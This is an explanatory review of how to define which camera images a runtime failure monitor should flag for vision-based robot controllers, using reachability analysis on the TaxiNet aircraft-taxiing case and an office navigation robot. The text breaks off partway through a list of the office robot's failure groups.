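# Specifying unsafe inputs for runtime monitors of vision-based robot controllers

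## Robots that steer by camera, and the monitors that watch them

A vision-based controller is a control policy, at least partly learned from data, that turns camera images into steering or motion commands. Driverless cars, drones and experimental aircraft use such controllers. Cameras are cheap and record a great deal, but learned vision can fail in ways its designers did not foresee. For example, a shadow or an unfamiliar stripe of paint can shift the estimate of where the robot is, causing it to steer incorrectly. A runtime monitor is an added component that checks the robot's inputs or internal signals during operation and raises an alarm when failure is likely, ideally early enough for a safer manoeuvre.

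To build a monitor, engineers first have to decide which images should set off the alarm. They can't judge danger from the image alone, because the same picture of a wall may be harmless for a robot standing still but mean that a fast drone is about to crash. The robot may also end up working in a place or in weather that nobody had pictures of when they built the monitor.

### The closed loop

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) describes the robot by its state x, which lists physical variables such as position, heading and speed. The environment parameter d covers anything outside the robot that changes the image, such as location, weather and time of day. The sensor map S produces an image from both, I = S(x, d). The controller π turns the image into a command, u = π(I), and the dynamics f give the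 rate at which the state changes under that command, ẋ = f(x, u). The system is called a closed loop because each command changes the state, which changes the next image and therefore the next command.

Substituting the sensor map S into the controller π makes the command u a function of only the state x and the environment d: u = π(S(x, d)). This matters later because a state may have three or five variables, while an image has thousands.

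The failure set contains the states that count as failures, such as contact with an obstacle. A closed-loop failure occurs when the controller, camera and dynamics together bring the robot into that set. This differs from a mistake by the vision module. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, point out that the same prediction error can be far worse for a fast drone near a wall than in an empty hallway. Roughly, a monitor should raise an alarm for images the camera records at states from which the closed-loop system ends up in the failure set.

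### TaxiNet, the running example

Much of the research on this problem shares one test case, an aircraft that has to roll down a runway without leaving it. The aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan in the flight simulator X-Plane, moving at a constant 5 m/s. A camera on the right wing feeds a neural network, the network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its nose points away from it, and a proportional controller (one whose correction grows with the estimated error) steers. In the version that Chakraborty and colleagues use, the parts of the loop are these:

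| Part of the loop | In TaxiNet |
|---|---|
| State x | distance from the centreline p, distance along the runway y, heading error θ |
| Environment parameter d | time of day (morning, evening, night) and cloud (clear, overcast) |
| Sensor map S | X-Plane's virtual camera on the right wing |
| Controller π | network estimates p̂ and θ̂ from the image, then u = tan(−0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂) |
| Dynamics f | ṗ = v sin θ, ẏ = v cos θ, θ̇ = u, with v = 5 m/s |
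| Failure set | \|p\| ≥ 10 m on the main test runway |

Chakraborty and Bansal's earlier paper gives the sideways speed as v cos θ. With the heading θ measured from the centreline, the correct form is v sin θ, because v cos θ would make an aircraft pointing straight down the runway move sideways at full speed.

The other detail is the unit of angle, which appears to be degrees. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists the heading error in radians but gives the range of starting headings in degrees. In *CS236G_VerifyGAN*, Katz, Corso and Strong's code repository for verifying this controller, the data labels are metres for distance and degrees for heading. The steering law also suggests degrees. If the number inside the tangent were in radians, an aircraft 2.2 m off the centreline would push it past a quarter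 turn, where the tangent jumps between positive and negative infinity. In degrees, an aircraft 5 m off the line and pointing straight ahead gets a value of −3.7 degrees, whose tangent is about −0.065. Since u is a turning rate in radians per second, the nose turns back towards the centreline at a reasonable 3.7 degrees per second.

Under the same law, an aircraft can stay on the runway despite a vision error. If the network's distance estimate is always wrong by 3 m, an aircraft that starts on the centreline settles on a parallel line 3 m away, well inside the runway, because the controller stops correcting when the *estimate* is zero. A constant error of 11 m would take it onto the grass.

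The division between state and environment is partly a matter of convenience. Chakraborty and colleagues include the distance along the runway in the state, because the tarmac looks different from one stretch to the next. Akinwande and colleagues include only p and θ, and treat the distance along the runway as another source of variation in the image.

The failure set is also a choice. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) separates a taxiing aircraft's functional objective, which is to keep both errors within set bounds, from its safety objective, which is not to run off the side. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) used a much tighter test in many of its experiments, requiring the aircraft to come within 1.5 m of the centreline within ten seconds and stay there. A controller can fail that test on every run without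 ever leaving the runway. Whoever defines the failure set therefore decides much of what makes an image unsafe before looking at any images.

### Alarms, fallbacks and the two ways to be wrong

Ordinary testing can miss serious weaknesses in a controller of this sort. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, ran an early version, with a different steering law, through 400 simulated taxi runs under four cloud conditions. After 20 seconds the aircraft was on average 0.29 m from the centreline and never more than about a metre away. They then used a search algorithm to disturb the images in the most damaging way it could find. Changing each pixel by 2.8 percent of its brightness range, over 26 successive frames, was enough to take the aircraft off the taxiway. Natural disturbances are not chosen to do damage,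 but the 400 good runs in fair conditions had not revealed this weakness.

A monitor is meant to catch failures that such testing misses. In its simplest form, it is a failure detector, FD(I), a function that takes the current image I and outputs 1 for an alarm and 0 for no alarm. It usually contains a classifier that scores each image, and it raises the alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The robot executes π(I) as long as FD(I) = 0 and switches to a fallback controller when FD(I) = 1.

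Chakraborty and colleagues tried two fallbacks for TaxiNet. One keeps the steering law but replaces the network's estimates with noisy position and heading readings from another sensor, such as GPS. The other cuts the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s at every alarm, until the monitor classifies a camera image as safe or the aircraft stops. The system ran at 25 cycles a second with the monitor and fallback, compared with 33 for the controller alone. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) modelled a system that aborts only after a set number of failed checks in a row, which should filter out stray false alarms but delays the abort.

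The monitor has to raise alarms early because the fallback slows the aircraft gradually. At 25 alarms a second, the aircraft loses 0.25 m/s every second, so it needs 20 seconds and 50 m to stop. If it held a heading 10 degrees away from the centreline while stopping, it would drift almost 9 m sideways, and 10 m counts as failure. An alarm at the edge of the runway would come too late, so the monitor has to react to images from well before the failure, when nothing may yet look wrong.

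It can be wrong in two ways. It can stay silent on an unsafe image, a missed failure, or raise an alarm on a safe one, a false alarm. Recall is the share of truly unsafe images that the monitor flags:

recall = true alarms / (true alarms + missed failures)

A monitor's recall is the share of unsafe images that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of safe images that it flags. Both are needed to judge a monitor, because one that flags every image has perfect recall but keeps the robot permanently in fallback. The designer can raise recall by setting the threshold so that the monitor flags every image the classifier is not very sure is safe, but many of those images are in fact safe, so the false alarm rate rises too.

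The rarer unsafe images are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. In an invented example, a monitor with 99 percent recall and a 10 percent false alarm rate checks 10,000 images, of which 500 are unsafe. It catches 495 of the unsafe images but also flags 950 safe ones. About two in three alarms are therefore false, and a human supervisor would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

Recall is also measured per image, so it does not show how many crashes a monitor would fail to warn of. An aircraft drifting off the runway records many frames, and missing one hardly matters if the next sets off the alarm. But neighbouring frames look alike, so misses probably come in clusters. A monitor with 99 percent recall might miss a frame or two in every drift, which is harmless, or it might miss every frame in one drift out of a hundred.

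### Why nobody can simply list the unsafe images

Unsafe inputs can't be specified by listing them all, because there are too many possible images. Julian and colleagues started from colour images of 200 by 360 pixels (216,000 brightness values each) and shrank them to 8 by 16 grey pixels before passing them to the network. Even if each of those 128 pixels could only be black or white, there would be about 3 × 10³⁸ different images, nearly all of them noise. As Chakraborty and Bansal remark, not every array of pixel values is a valid picture of the real world, so it is difficult to define even the full set of inputs, let alone the dangerous part of it.

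The designer wants the set of images that the camera could actually record at a given state, but nobody knows how to define that set mathematically. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of a requirement on "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". Those images depend on what the car looks like, on the weather and on everything else on the road.

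No formula gives the camera image for each state, so one approach is to train a second network to generate images from states, then verify the control loop with that network in place of the camera. On an emergency-braking task with grey images of 32 by 32 pixels, Cai and colleagues divided the state space into cells and could not determine whether 38 percent of them were safe. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues resolved all 10,000 cells and found 6,536 of them safe. The size of the problem is therefore less of an obstacle than it was, at least for small images. However, the proofs apply to the image-generating network, and Akinwande and colleagues write that no formal guarantee connects it to the real camera.

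A designer without a formula for S can also sample it using a photorealistic simulator. Chakraborty and colleagues take about a million samples, each an image rendered by X-Plane for one state and one setting of the environment, and use them to compute an approximate set of dangerous states. But a simulator can only render what somebody has modelled. For a runway that nobody has surveyed, or a warehouse whose owner will rearrange the shelves next month, the designer has neither a formula for S nor samples from it.

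### Three kinds of ignorance about the environment

"Unknown environment" can mean rather different things, and a method that copes with one of them may be no help with another.

In the mildest case, the designer knows which parameters matter but not what values they will take. TaxiNet's time of day and cloud cover are examples. Nobody can tell in advance whether the aircraft will taxi on a clear morning or an overcast night, but there are only six combinations, and the simulator can render them all. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so ten parameters with three values each give 59,049 combinations.

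The problem is worse when the environment contains features the model has no parameter for. Real taxiways have skid marks, reflective puddles and paint spots, as Julian and colleagues note, and varying the time of day and cloud conditions will never produce these. Chakraborty and colleagues had this problem with their monitor. One test runway had yellow lines, which no runway in the training data had. The lines misled TaxiNet, and the monitor predicted the resulting failures poorly. Foreseeing a feature is also not enough to model it. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* lists invisible or obscured centreline markings among the causes of a runway excursion. That entry is sound for a hazard analysis, but rubber, snow, standing water and glare can all hide markings, and each produces a different image.

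Finally, the environment can change while the robot is moving. Chakraborty and colleagues hold d fixed over the ten seconds for which they predict the aircraft's path, which is reasonable for the time of day but less so for a cloud's shadow. Cai and colleagues' formal model instead lets the environment take a new value at every control step, in any order. A proof under that assumption covers every possible sequence of changes, even noon and dusk alternating twenty times a second, so it can classify a state as unsafe when no realistic sequence would make it dangerous. Holding d fixed can miss real dangers, because an aircraft that stays on the runway in constant sun and in constant cloud might still leave it if one gave way to the other halfway down.

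## What makes an image unsafe

An image is unsafe because of where the robot goes after recording it. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore first define which states are unsafe, and extend that definition to images only in the last step.

Let ζ(τ; x, d) be the robot's state τ seconds after it starts from state x in environment d, with the vision-based controller steering all the way. Let O be the failure set and T the time horizon, meaning how many seconds ahead the designer looks. The backward reachable tube contains every starting point from which the robot enters the failure set within that time:

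tube = {(x, d) : ζ(τ; x, d) ∈ O for some τ between 0 and T}

The unsafe input set contains the images that the camera records at those points:

unsafe inputs = {S(x, d) : (x, d) ∈ tube}

The tube has to contain pairs of state and environment, because the same state can be safe in one environment and unsafe in another. At 110 m along the main test runway, Chakraborty and colleagues found a state from which the aircraft left the runway in the morning but not at night. In daylight the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, but at night the marking was too dim to mislead it. At 190 m they found a state that was safe in the morning but unsafe at night, when the network could no longer make out the centreline.

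The definition also has a graded version. For TaxiNet, the distance left before failure is 10 − |p| metres, which becomes negative once the aircraft is off the runway. The minimum of this distance over the next T seconds measures how close the aircraft will come to leaving the runway or, if negative, how far off it will go. The tube is the set of points where that minimum is zero or less.

### Every image on the way to a failure

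Suppose an aircraft leaves the runway seven seconds after it starts, and the horizon is ten seconds. Three seconds into the run, it is in a state from which it will leave the runway in four seconds. That state is therefore also in the tube, and the image recorded there is unsafe.

The same argument works for any failing run. If the robot enters the failure set at time τ ≤ T and was in state x′ at any earlier time s, a new run from x′ follows the rest of the same path and fails after τ − s seconds, which is also within the horizon. So every image from the start of the run to the moment of failure is in the unsafe set.

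This assumes that the controller has no memory, so its command depends only on the current image, and that the environment stays fixed. If the controller averages its last ten frames, or a cloud covers the sun halfway down the runway, restarting from x′ may produce a different trajectory. The usual fix is to add the missing information to the state, for instance by including the last ten frames in x.

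As a result, nobody has to find the frame on which things went wrong. The set also includes images that the network interprets correctly, because an aircraft may be so close to the edge, and pointing so far outwards, that a correct estimate comes too late.

### A worked example

Take an aircraft 9 m to the right of the centreline, heading 10 degrees outwards. It has one metre of runway left. If it turns back at a constant rate u, it keeps drifting outwards until its nose is parallel to the centreline. Its sideways speed at heading θ is v sin θ, and adding this up over the turn gives

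further drift = v(1 − cos θ) / |u|

With v = 5 m/s and θ = 10 degrees, the numerator is 0.076. The turn rate comes from the steering law, u = tan(−0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂), with the angle in degrees.

Suppose the network gets the heading right and only the position estimate varies:

| Estimated position | Error | Turn rate (rad/s) | Further drift | Farthest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m (correct) | 0 m | −0.196 | 0.39 m | 9.39 m, on the runway |
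| 1 m | 8 m | −0.090 | 0.84 m | 9.84 m, on the runway |
| −4 m | 13 m | −0.025 | 3.0 m | 12.0 m, off the runway |

On a runway 20 m wide, an aircraft that starts 9 m from the centerline stays on the runway despite an error of 8 m, because the heading estimate alone makes it turn back almost sharply enough. It leaves the runway when the error reaches about 9 m. If it starts 9.6 m from the centerline, an error of about 1 m is enough to make it leave the runway, so no single error threshold can be right for both states.

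The table assumes that the aircraft holds the turn rate it gets from the first image, but it sees a new image every few hundredths of a second. Suppose the network keeps estimating 1 m while correctly estimating the change in heading. The turn then weakens as the heading error shrinks, the total drift grows to about 1.3 m, and the aircraft ends up on the grass. So the same first image, with the same 8 m error, can be safe or unsafe depending on the errors the network makes afterwards. Anyone who labels each image only by the network's error on it will miss this.

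### Error, disagreement and unfamiliarity

Three other ways of labelling images are common, partly because they are easier to apply. Chakraborty and colleagues compared each with the tube for TaxiNet.

The simplest approach is to label an image a failure if the network's prediction error on it exceeds a threshold. This produced mistakes in both directions. The simulated aircraft recovered from one state with a large error and stayed on the runway, but it left the runway from another state where the error was below the threshold. Raising or lowering the threshold did not solve the problem, as expected from the worked example. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023) had already reported the same pattern in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*.

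The second method uses an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting weights. If their estimates for an image vary too much, the method counts the image as a failure. With five versions of TaxiNet, this method also made both kinds of error. In one corner of the state space, the five networks gave similar but wrong estimates, so the method passed images that led to failure. Near the middle, where the aircraft was safe, their estimates varied too much, so the method flagged harmless images. Neither error is very surprising, because five networks trained on the same pictures are likely to be misled by the same stripe, and the steering can compensate for small differences near the centreline.

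The third method, Sketching Curvature for Out-of-Distribution Detection (SCOD), measures unfamiliarity. Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, start from the fact that training leaves many of a network's weights only loosely determined. Some changes to the weights would alter the outputs on the training images a great deal, while others would hardly matter. SCOD works out which are which from the network's gradients on the training data, storing a compressed version because the full matrix would be far too large. For a new image it then computes

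Unc(I) = Tr(F Σ)

Here Σ describes how far the weights could vary while still fitting the training data, and F describes how sensitive the output for the new image is to each change in the weights. The result is roughly how much the output would change if the weights varied within that range. If it is high, the training data did little to determine the network's output for that image.

Sharma and colleagues tested SCOD on six problems, including TaxiNet, where they trained the network only on clear mornings and counted images from other times of day and other weather as unfamiliar. Overall, SCOD distinguished familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than the other methods that work on an already trained network. But this test classifies images by where they came from, and an aircraft can still taxi well at an unfamiliar time of day. The misleading side marking at 110 m causes the failure in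 the morning but not at night, yet for a network trained only on mornings, it would be familiar in the morning and unfamiliar at night. Sharma and colleagues leave adapting SCOD to the downstream control task for future work.

In the 2024 comparison, SCOD matched the tube better than the other two methods but still missed true failures, particularly in the left half of the state space. The evidence for false alarms is weaker because Chakraborty and colleagues argue that the rest of the system may correct an uncertain estimate but don't describe a specific run where this happened.

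The comparison is convincing on the main point but imprecise. It consists of maps for a test environment at a few thresholds per method, with no count of the states each method got wrong. The tube is also the standard used to judge the methods, so any other definition will count as wrong for some states. The pair of simulated runs is the best evidence, because whether an aircraft ended up on the grass does not depend on which definition is used.

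Research on self-driving cars has found a similar gap. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) looked for scenes in which a robot had failed to forecast other road users' movements, choosing them either by the average distance between forecast and actual path or by regret, which measures how much better the robot could have acted in hindsight. The two methods agreed on only 35 percent of the scenes, while two variants of the regret measure agreed on 95 percent. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores its monitor separately on misperceptions and on hazardous misperceptions, since ideally the monitor should intervene only for the hazardous ones.

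Prediction error, disagreement and unfamiliarity can still be useful clues, though they don't define what the monitor should catch. They are available even when nobody can compute a tube. Unfamiliarity also requires no examples of failure, which is why novelty detectors for robot arms use it.

### States that better vision would not save

To separate out failures that have little to do with vision, Chakraborty and Bansal computed a second tube for an ideal system, in which the steering law receives the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. This tube lay strictly inside the actual one. The extra states in the actual tube were mostly near the sides of the runway, where the aircraft points away from the centreline, the camera captures only a small part of the tarmac, and the network's errors are unusually large.

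Vision errors can also remove a state from the tube. Under the simple formula above, an aircraft at 9.65 m, again heading 10 degrees outwards, drifts to 10.02 m and fails when its estimate is perfect. If the network wrongly places it at 11 m, the aircraft turns harder, drifts only to 9.99 m and avoids failure.

Even with perfect vision, a controller can steer less well than the aircraft allows. One that turned twice as hard would have stopped the same aircraft at about 9.84 m. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) starts with a stricter definition of the backward reachable tube, which includes only the states from which no sequence of commands can guarantee safety against the worst possible disturbance. That tube depends on the robot's physical limits, such as how sharply it can turn. To check a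 fixed controller, the paper uses a different tube, containing the states from which some pattern of vision errors within given bounds leads to failure. Because two papers can use "backward reachable tube" for quite different sets, readers have to check whether the controller is fixed.

If a state will lead to failure under any controller, its image is unsafe and flagging it counts towards recall, but the alarm is useless because no fallback can help. Such images may also be the easiest to recognise, with the edge of the runway right in front of the camera. Including them in recall could therefore make a monitor look better than it is.

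One way to avoid this problem is to include the backup manoeuvre in the definition of a hazard. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) labels an action a hazard if, once the robot has taken it, the backup manoeuvre can no longer prevent a collision. The paper considers only actions proposed while the backup would still work, so each correct alarm comes in time. However, the alarm comes at the last possible moment, and preventing a collision then depends on the backup performing as expected. The tube gives earlier warning, up to T seconds before the failure.

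### One image, two futures

Gupta and colleagues label an image unsafe if and only if the state is in the tube. This rule works only if each image belongs to a single state. If a safe state and an unsafe state produce the same image, the rule makes that image both safe and unsafe. The set definition avoids this contradiction by counting an image as unsafe if at least one unsafe state produces it. But a monitor that follows this definition will raise a false alarm whenever the robot is in that safe state.

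If a safe state and an unsafe state produce the same image, any monitor that receives only that image must classify both the same way, so it misclassifies one of them. Mootz and colleagues prove this for safety filters that rely on a world model's latent state, which is a compressed version of the observation. The same reasoning applies to a single image.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a test in which camera images don't show whether a movement is unsafe. A real robot arm must tilt an opaque bottle without spilling, and the images don't reveal whether the bottle is full of rice or empty until rice comes out. Before any adjustment, the camera-only model estimated the chance of a spill at below 20 percent for more than half of the movements that caused one. The researchers then lowered the alarm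 threshold until the monitor would let only about 12 percent of spills through. The monitor then stopped 86 percent of the pours with a full bottle, but also 82 percent of those with an empty one. Adding a touch sensor to the gripper supplied the missing information about the bottle. The monitor still stopped 86 percent of the pours with a full bottle, but only 40 percent of those with an empty one.

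In a second task, the arm had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before it overheated. Kim and colleagues estimate that an ordinary colour image removes about 22 percent of the uncertainty about whether the wax is too hot, compared with 80 percent for an infrared image. A simple classifier on the colour images was still right 87 percent of the time, which shows that accuracy can overstate how well a monitor works when most examples are safe.

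A monitor can also discard information. In an experiment by Mootz and colleagues, a planner steers a ball through a small maze containing one block. They made 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball, speed and proposed push, but moved the block so that the push was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. Although the block was visible to the camera, a filter using the planner's latent state treated both scenes the same in every pair, refusing both pushes in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. With a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels, the filter judged both scenes correctly in 86 percent of the pairs.

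They also propose measuring how serious the problem is by grouping similar cases into cells and calculating the overlap, which is the share of safe cases that land in a cell with at least one unsafe case. To catch every unsafe case in the data, a filter that gives one answer per cell must reject at least that share of the safe cases. The overlap was 96 to 97 percent for the planner's latent state and 44 to 46 percent for the separate encoder. A filter that can distinguish between cases within a cell may reject fewer safe ones, so these figures don't show how many a deployed filter would reject.

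Exact duplicates are probably rare for TaxiNet, but near-duplicates are unavoidable. Two states a centimetre apart on either side of the tube's boundary have opposite labels and almost identical images. Chakraborty and colleagues found that their monitor's mistakes clustered along this boundary.

Extra frames help in some cases but not all. Two consecutive images show how fast a drone is approaching a wall, which a single image can't show, but they don't show what is inside a closed bottle.

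### The chance of danger depends on the sample

When the same image can be followed by either a safe or an unsafe outcome, a monitor can estimate the chance that the robot will stay safe. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) predicts this chance from a short series of images instead of giving a yes or no. The predictions are meant to be calibrated, so that when the monitor gives a 70 percent chance of staying safe, the robot stays safe about 70 percent of the time. In the paper's tests on racing cars and a balancing task, calibration was easier to achieve over long horizons than correct yes-or-no labels.

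But the probability is not a property of the image alone. Imagine two runways that look exactly alike from where the aircraft is now. On one of them, a painted stripe farther along will mislead the network and take the aircraft off. The other has no stripe. By Bayes' rule,

P(unsafe | I) = P(I | striped) P(striped) / [P(I | striped) P(striped) + P(I | plain) P(plain)]

Both runways are equally likely to produce this image, so those terms cancel and the chance of danger is P(striped), the share of striped runways. If 10 percent of the designer's samples come from striped runways, that chance is 10 percent. The same image has an 80 percent chance of danger if the aircraft goes into service at an airport where 80 percent of taxi runs are on striped runways.

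A monitor whose alarm threshold is a 50 percent probability that the image is unsafe would not raise an alarm here. That would be correct 90 percent of the time in the designer's data, but at the airport it would be wrong 80 percent of the time. More samples in the old proportions would only reinforce the monitor's 10 percent estimate. A novelty detector wouldn't help either, because the image already appears in the designer's data.

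The effect is just as strong for images that are only partly ambiguous. Raising the share of striped runways from 10 to 80 percent multiplies the odds of a striped runway by 36, from 1:9 to 4:1. If each kind of runway still looks the way it did in the samples, an image that a well-calibrated monitor rated 1 percent likely to be dangerous is now about 27 percent likely to be dangerous.

Simulated datasets rarely contain states in realistic proportions. Chakraborty and colleagues sample states evenly across the width of the runway and across headings, but an aircraft taxiing normally spends most of its time near the centreline. Sampling evenly is sensible for finding failures, but the score from a monitor trained on such data shouldn't be mistaken for the real chance of an accident.

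An image is in the unsafe set if any combination of state and environment on the designer's list makes it dangerous, however rare that combination is. Because the set depends on the list, adding one unusual runway could make a very common image unsafe, and the monitor would then have to raise the alarm whenever that image appeared on ordinary runways too.

### Unsafe for which controller, and for how long

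Changing the controller changes the tube, even if the cameras and the runway stay the same. Lin and colleagues show this by varying only the two coefficients in TaxiNet's steering law. They set bounds that cover 99.7 percent of the vision errors observed on test images and assume the worst pattern of errors within those bounds. An aircraft starting on the centreline can then leave the runway with the original coefficients, but stays on it with some others. Too strong a reaction to the position estimate makes the aircraft overcorrect, and too strong a reaction to the heading estimate lets it drift while it appears aligned. Any change to the controller, including retraining the network, therefore makes the old labels out of date.

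The horizon matters in the same way. An aircraft that starts on the centreline and holds a heading 10 degrees off drifts 0.87 m sideways each second and reaches the edge after 11.5 seconds, so its first images count as safe with a ten-second horizon. Gupta and colleagues used 8 seconds, Chakraborty and colleagues 10, and Lin and colleagues 20. Lin and colleagues also tested a rover moving at 1 m/s towards a single obstacle, and found that the tube's volume grew from 27.4 to 115.3 (in square metres times radians) as the horizon increased from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds.

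A longer horizon gives earlier warning but requires the environment to stay fixed for longer. The horizon should be at least long enough for the fallback to work. The gradual slowdown described earlier takes 20 seconds to stop the aircraft, so if the alarm came 10 seconds before failure, the aircraft would lose only half its speed in that time.

Finally, adding the fallback changes the control loop. Gupta and colleagues report that the slowdown shrank the tube from 25.75 to 18.24 percent of the state space on one runway. Chakraborty and colleagues report a drop from 25.75 to 14.83 percent with a newer monitor. The starting figures are identical although the two papers use different horizons and methods of computing the tube, so the difference between their results is hard to interpret.

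Some of the reduction may also come from aircraft leaving the runway later. An aircraft that would have left after nine seconds might, at lower speed, leave after twelve, and a ten-second tube counts that as safe. Whether slowing down prevents the exit or only delays it depends largely on how the model treats turning. Chakraborty and colleagues' equations let the aircraft turn at the same rate at any speed, so slowing down tightens the curve. In the worked example with an estimate of −4 m, going at 1 m/s instead of 5 m/s would cut the drift from 3.0 m to 0.6 m and keep the aircraft on the runway. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a model with the same turn rate at 5 m/s, but the rate falls as the aircraft slows, as in a car with the steering wheel held still. The aircraft then follows the same curve more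 slowly and drifts the full 3.0 m unless it stops first or a later image changes the steering.

Even when a designer updates the monitor, the image labels have to come from the loop without the monitor, because the alarm is supposed to predict what happens without intervention. Suppose the designer instead relabels the images using the smaller tube, computed with the monitor and fallback running. Images from which the fallback now keeps the aircraft on the runway would become safe. A monitor retrained on those labels would no longer raise the alarm for them, so the fallback would not start and the aircraft would leave the runway as before.

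## Computing the unsafe images with a simulator

Finding the tube requires knowing how a run ends from every starting state. Simulating all those runs is wasteful because runs that start close together pass through almost the same states, so the simulator renders almost the same images repeatedly. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability avoids this repetition by working backwards from the end of the time horizon, computing the outcome at each state from the outcomes at the states the robot reaches a moment later.

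### Working backwards

The calculation starts from the distance left before failure, which is 10 − |p| metres for TaxiNet. Its usual name is the signed distance, l(x), because it is negative inside the failure set. The value function V(x, t) is the smallest signed distance between time t and the horizon T for a robot that is in state x at time t:

V(x, t) = min { l(ζ(τ)) : τ between t and T }

The tube consists of the states where V(x, 0) ≤ 0. An aircraft that rolls onto the grass for a second and then comes back has a negative minimum, so its starting state is in the tube.

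Now take a short time step δ. The smallest distance occurs either now or later, so

V(x, t) = min { l(x), V(x + δf, t + δ) }

where f is the rate at which the state changes under the controller. At the horizon no time remains, so V(x, T) = l(x). From there the rule gives the values one step earlier, then one step before that, and so on back to t = 0.

As the step shrinks to zero, the rule becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman variational inequality:

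min { ∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(x, π̂(x)), l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0

Here π̂(x) is the controller's command for the image at state x, with the environment held fixed. The product ∇V · f, known as the Hamiltonian, is the rate at which V changes because the robot moves. Neither term in the braces may be negative, and at least one must be zero. The first is zero while the robot's closest approach to failure is still ahead, and V then stays constant along the run. When the second is zero, the robot is at its closest approach now.

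A simple case shows both. Suppose an aircraft is 5 m to the right of the centreline and keeps a heading 10 degrees outwards, which brings it 0.87 m closer to the runway edge every second. Its value V is 5 − 0.87(T − t). V rises by 0.87 per second as the remaining time shrinks, and the outward motion lowers it at the same rate, so the first term is zero. With ten seconds left, V is −3.7 and the state is in the tube. If the aircraft instead points 10 degrees inwards, it is closest to the edge now, so V = l = 5. The second term is then zero and the first is +0.87, which the equation allows.

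In the general form of the equation, the Hamiltonian also includes an optimisation over the control and an opposing disturbance. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) describes the value in that case as the worst-case safety margin when the controller steers as well as it can against the disturbance. TaxiNet's steering is already fixed, so there is nothing to optimise and the Hamiltonian is a plain product.

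### One image per grid point

The equation still contains π̂, which has no known formula because the camera has none. Chakraborty and Bansal noticed that a standard numerical solver doesn't need one, since it stores V on a regular grid and uses the dynamics only at the grid points. So they placed the simulator's virtual camera at every grid point, rendered the image, passed it to the controller and stored the resulting command. The solver could then use the stored commands in place of a formula. The unsafe images are those rendered at grid points where V is zero or less.

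For TaxiNet, the grid covered 11 m on either side of the centreline, 150 m along the runway and headings up to 28 degrees either way. With 101 points in each direction, it had 1,030,301 points. The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours, mostly for rendering images and running the network. Simulating a trajectory from every grid point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days, at 6 seconds each. (The paper gives the number of trajectories as about 100,000, but those would take only a week. The estimate of 67.5 days fits about a million.)

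The grid method saves time by rendering one image per starting state instead of one at every control step of every run. The whole grid took 6.5 hours, or about 23 milliseconds per point. The comparison somewhat favors the grid, since several computers could share the work of simulating the runs. A tester who only wants some examples of failure also wouldn't simulate a million runs, though a few examples wouldn't give a label for every state.

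The result is an approximation even if the simulator is perfect. Neighbouring grid points are 22 cm apart across the runway, 1.5 m apart along it and about half a degree apart in heading, and the solver has no images from between them. If a marking causes network errors only within a stretch of runway shorter than 1.5 m, the grid can miss them.

### What the tube showed on the runway

The tube was unusually large 110 m along the runway, especially to the right of the centreline. Chakraborty and Bansal simulated one run from that region, looked at its images, and found that a side marking was misleading the network.

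To test this explanation, they covered the marking with a tarmac-coloured patch and ran the simulation again from the same start. The aircraft stayed on the runway. They also blended the morning marking into the night image from the same state in varying proportions, so that only the marking's brightness varied, between its morning and night levels. The error in the position estimate shrank as the marking became dimmer. Because only the marking changed, these tests are good evidence that it caused the failure at that state. Its dimness at night also explains why night was safer than morning there.

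The tube was also larger when the aircraft started to the right of the centreline, whereas a tube computed with perfect vision was symmetric. The camera is on the right wing, so it captures more of the runway from the left side than from the right. A designer could act on this by moving the camera, without retraining anything.

### An office robot with five state variables

Chakraborty and Bansal's second test used a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal in an office without hitting anything. Its five state variables are two position coordinates, heading, forward speed and turning speed. A neural network takes a colour image, the two speeds and the goal's position, and outputs a waypoint, which is a nearby point to drive towards. A conventional planner then works out a smooth path to the waypoint. The images came from a simulator built on scans of real buildings at Stanford.

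They computed the states from which the robot reaches the goal without a collision, and treated all other states as unsafe. By that definition, a robot that avoids collisions but never reaches the goal also fails.

The grid had about 24 million points, and the computation took 6.5 days, including 6 days of rendering images and querying the network. Simulating a run from each point would have taken about 11,000 days (30 years), extrapolating from only ten runs. Some of the rendering was probably unnecessary. The image depends on position and heading but not speed, so about 55,000 images should have been enough. All 24 million network queries would still have been necessary, because the network also takes the speeds as inputs.

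The failures fell into several groups:

- **Close obstacles.** The robot turned away from table corners and chair legs, but not sharply enough. From close up, the camera captures only part of the object. When the robot started farther back from the same chairs, it reached the goal.
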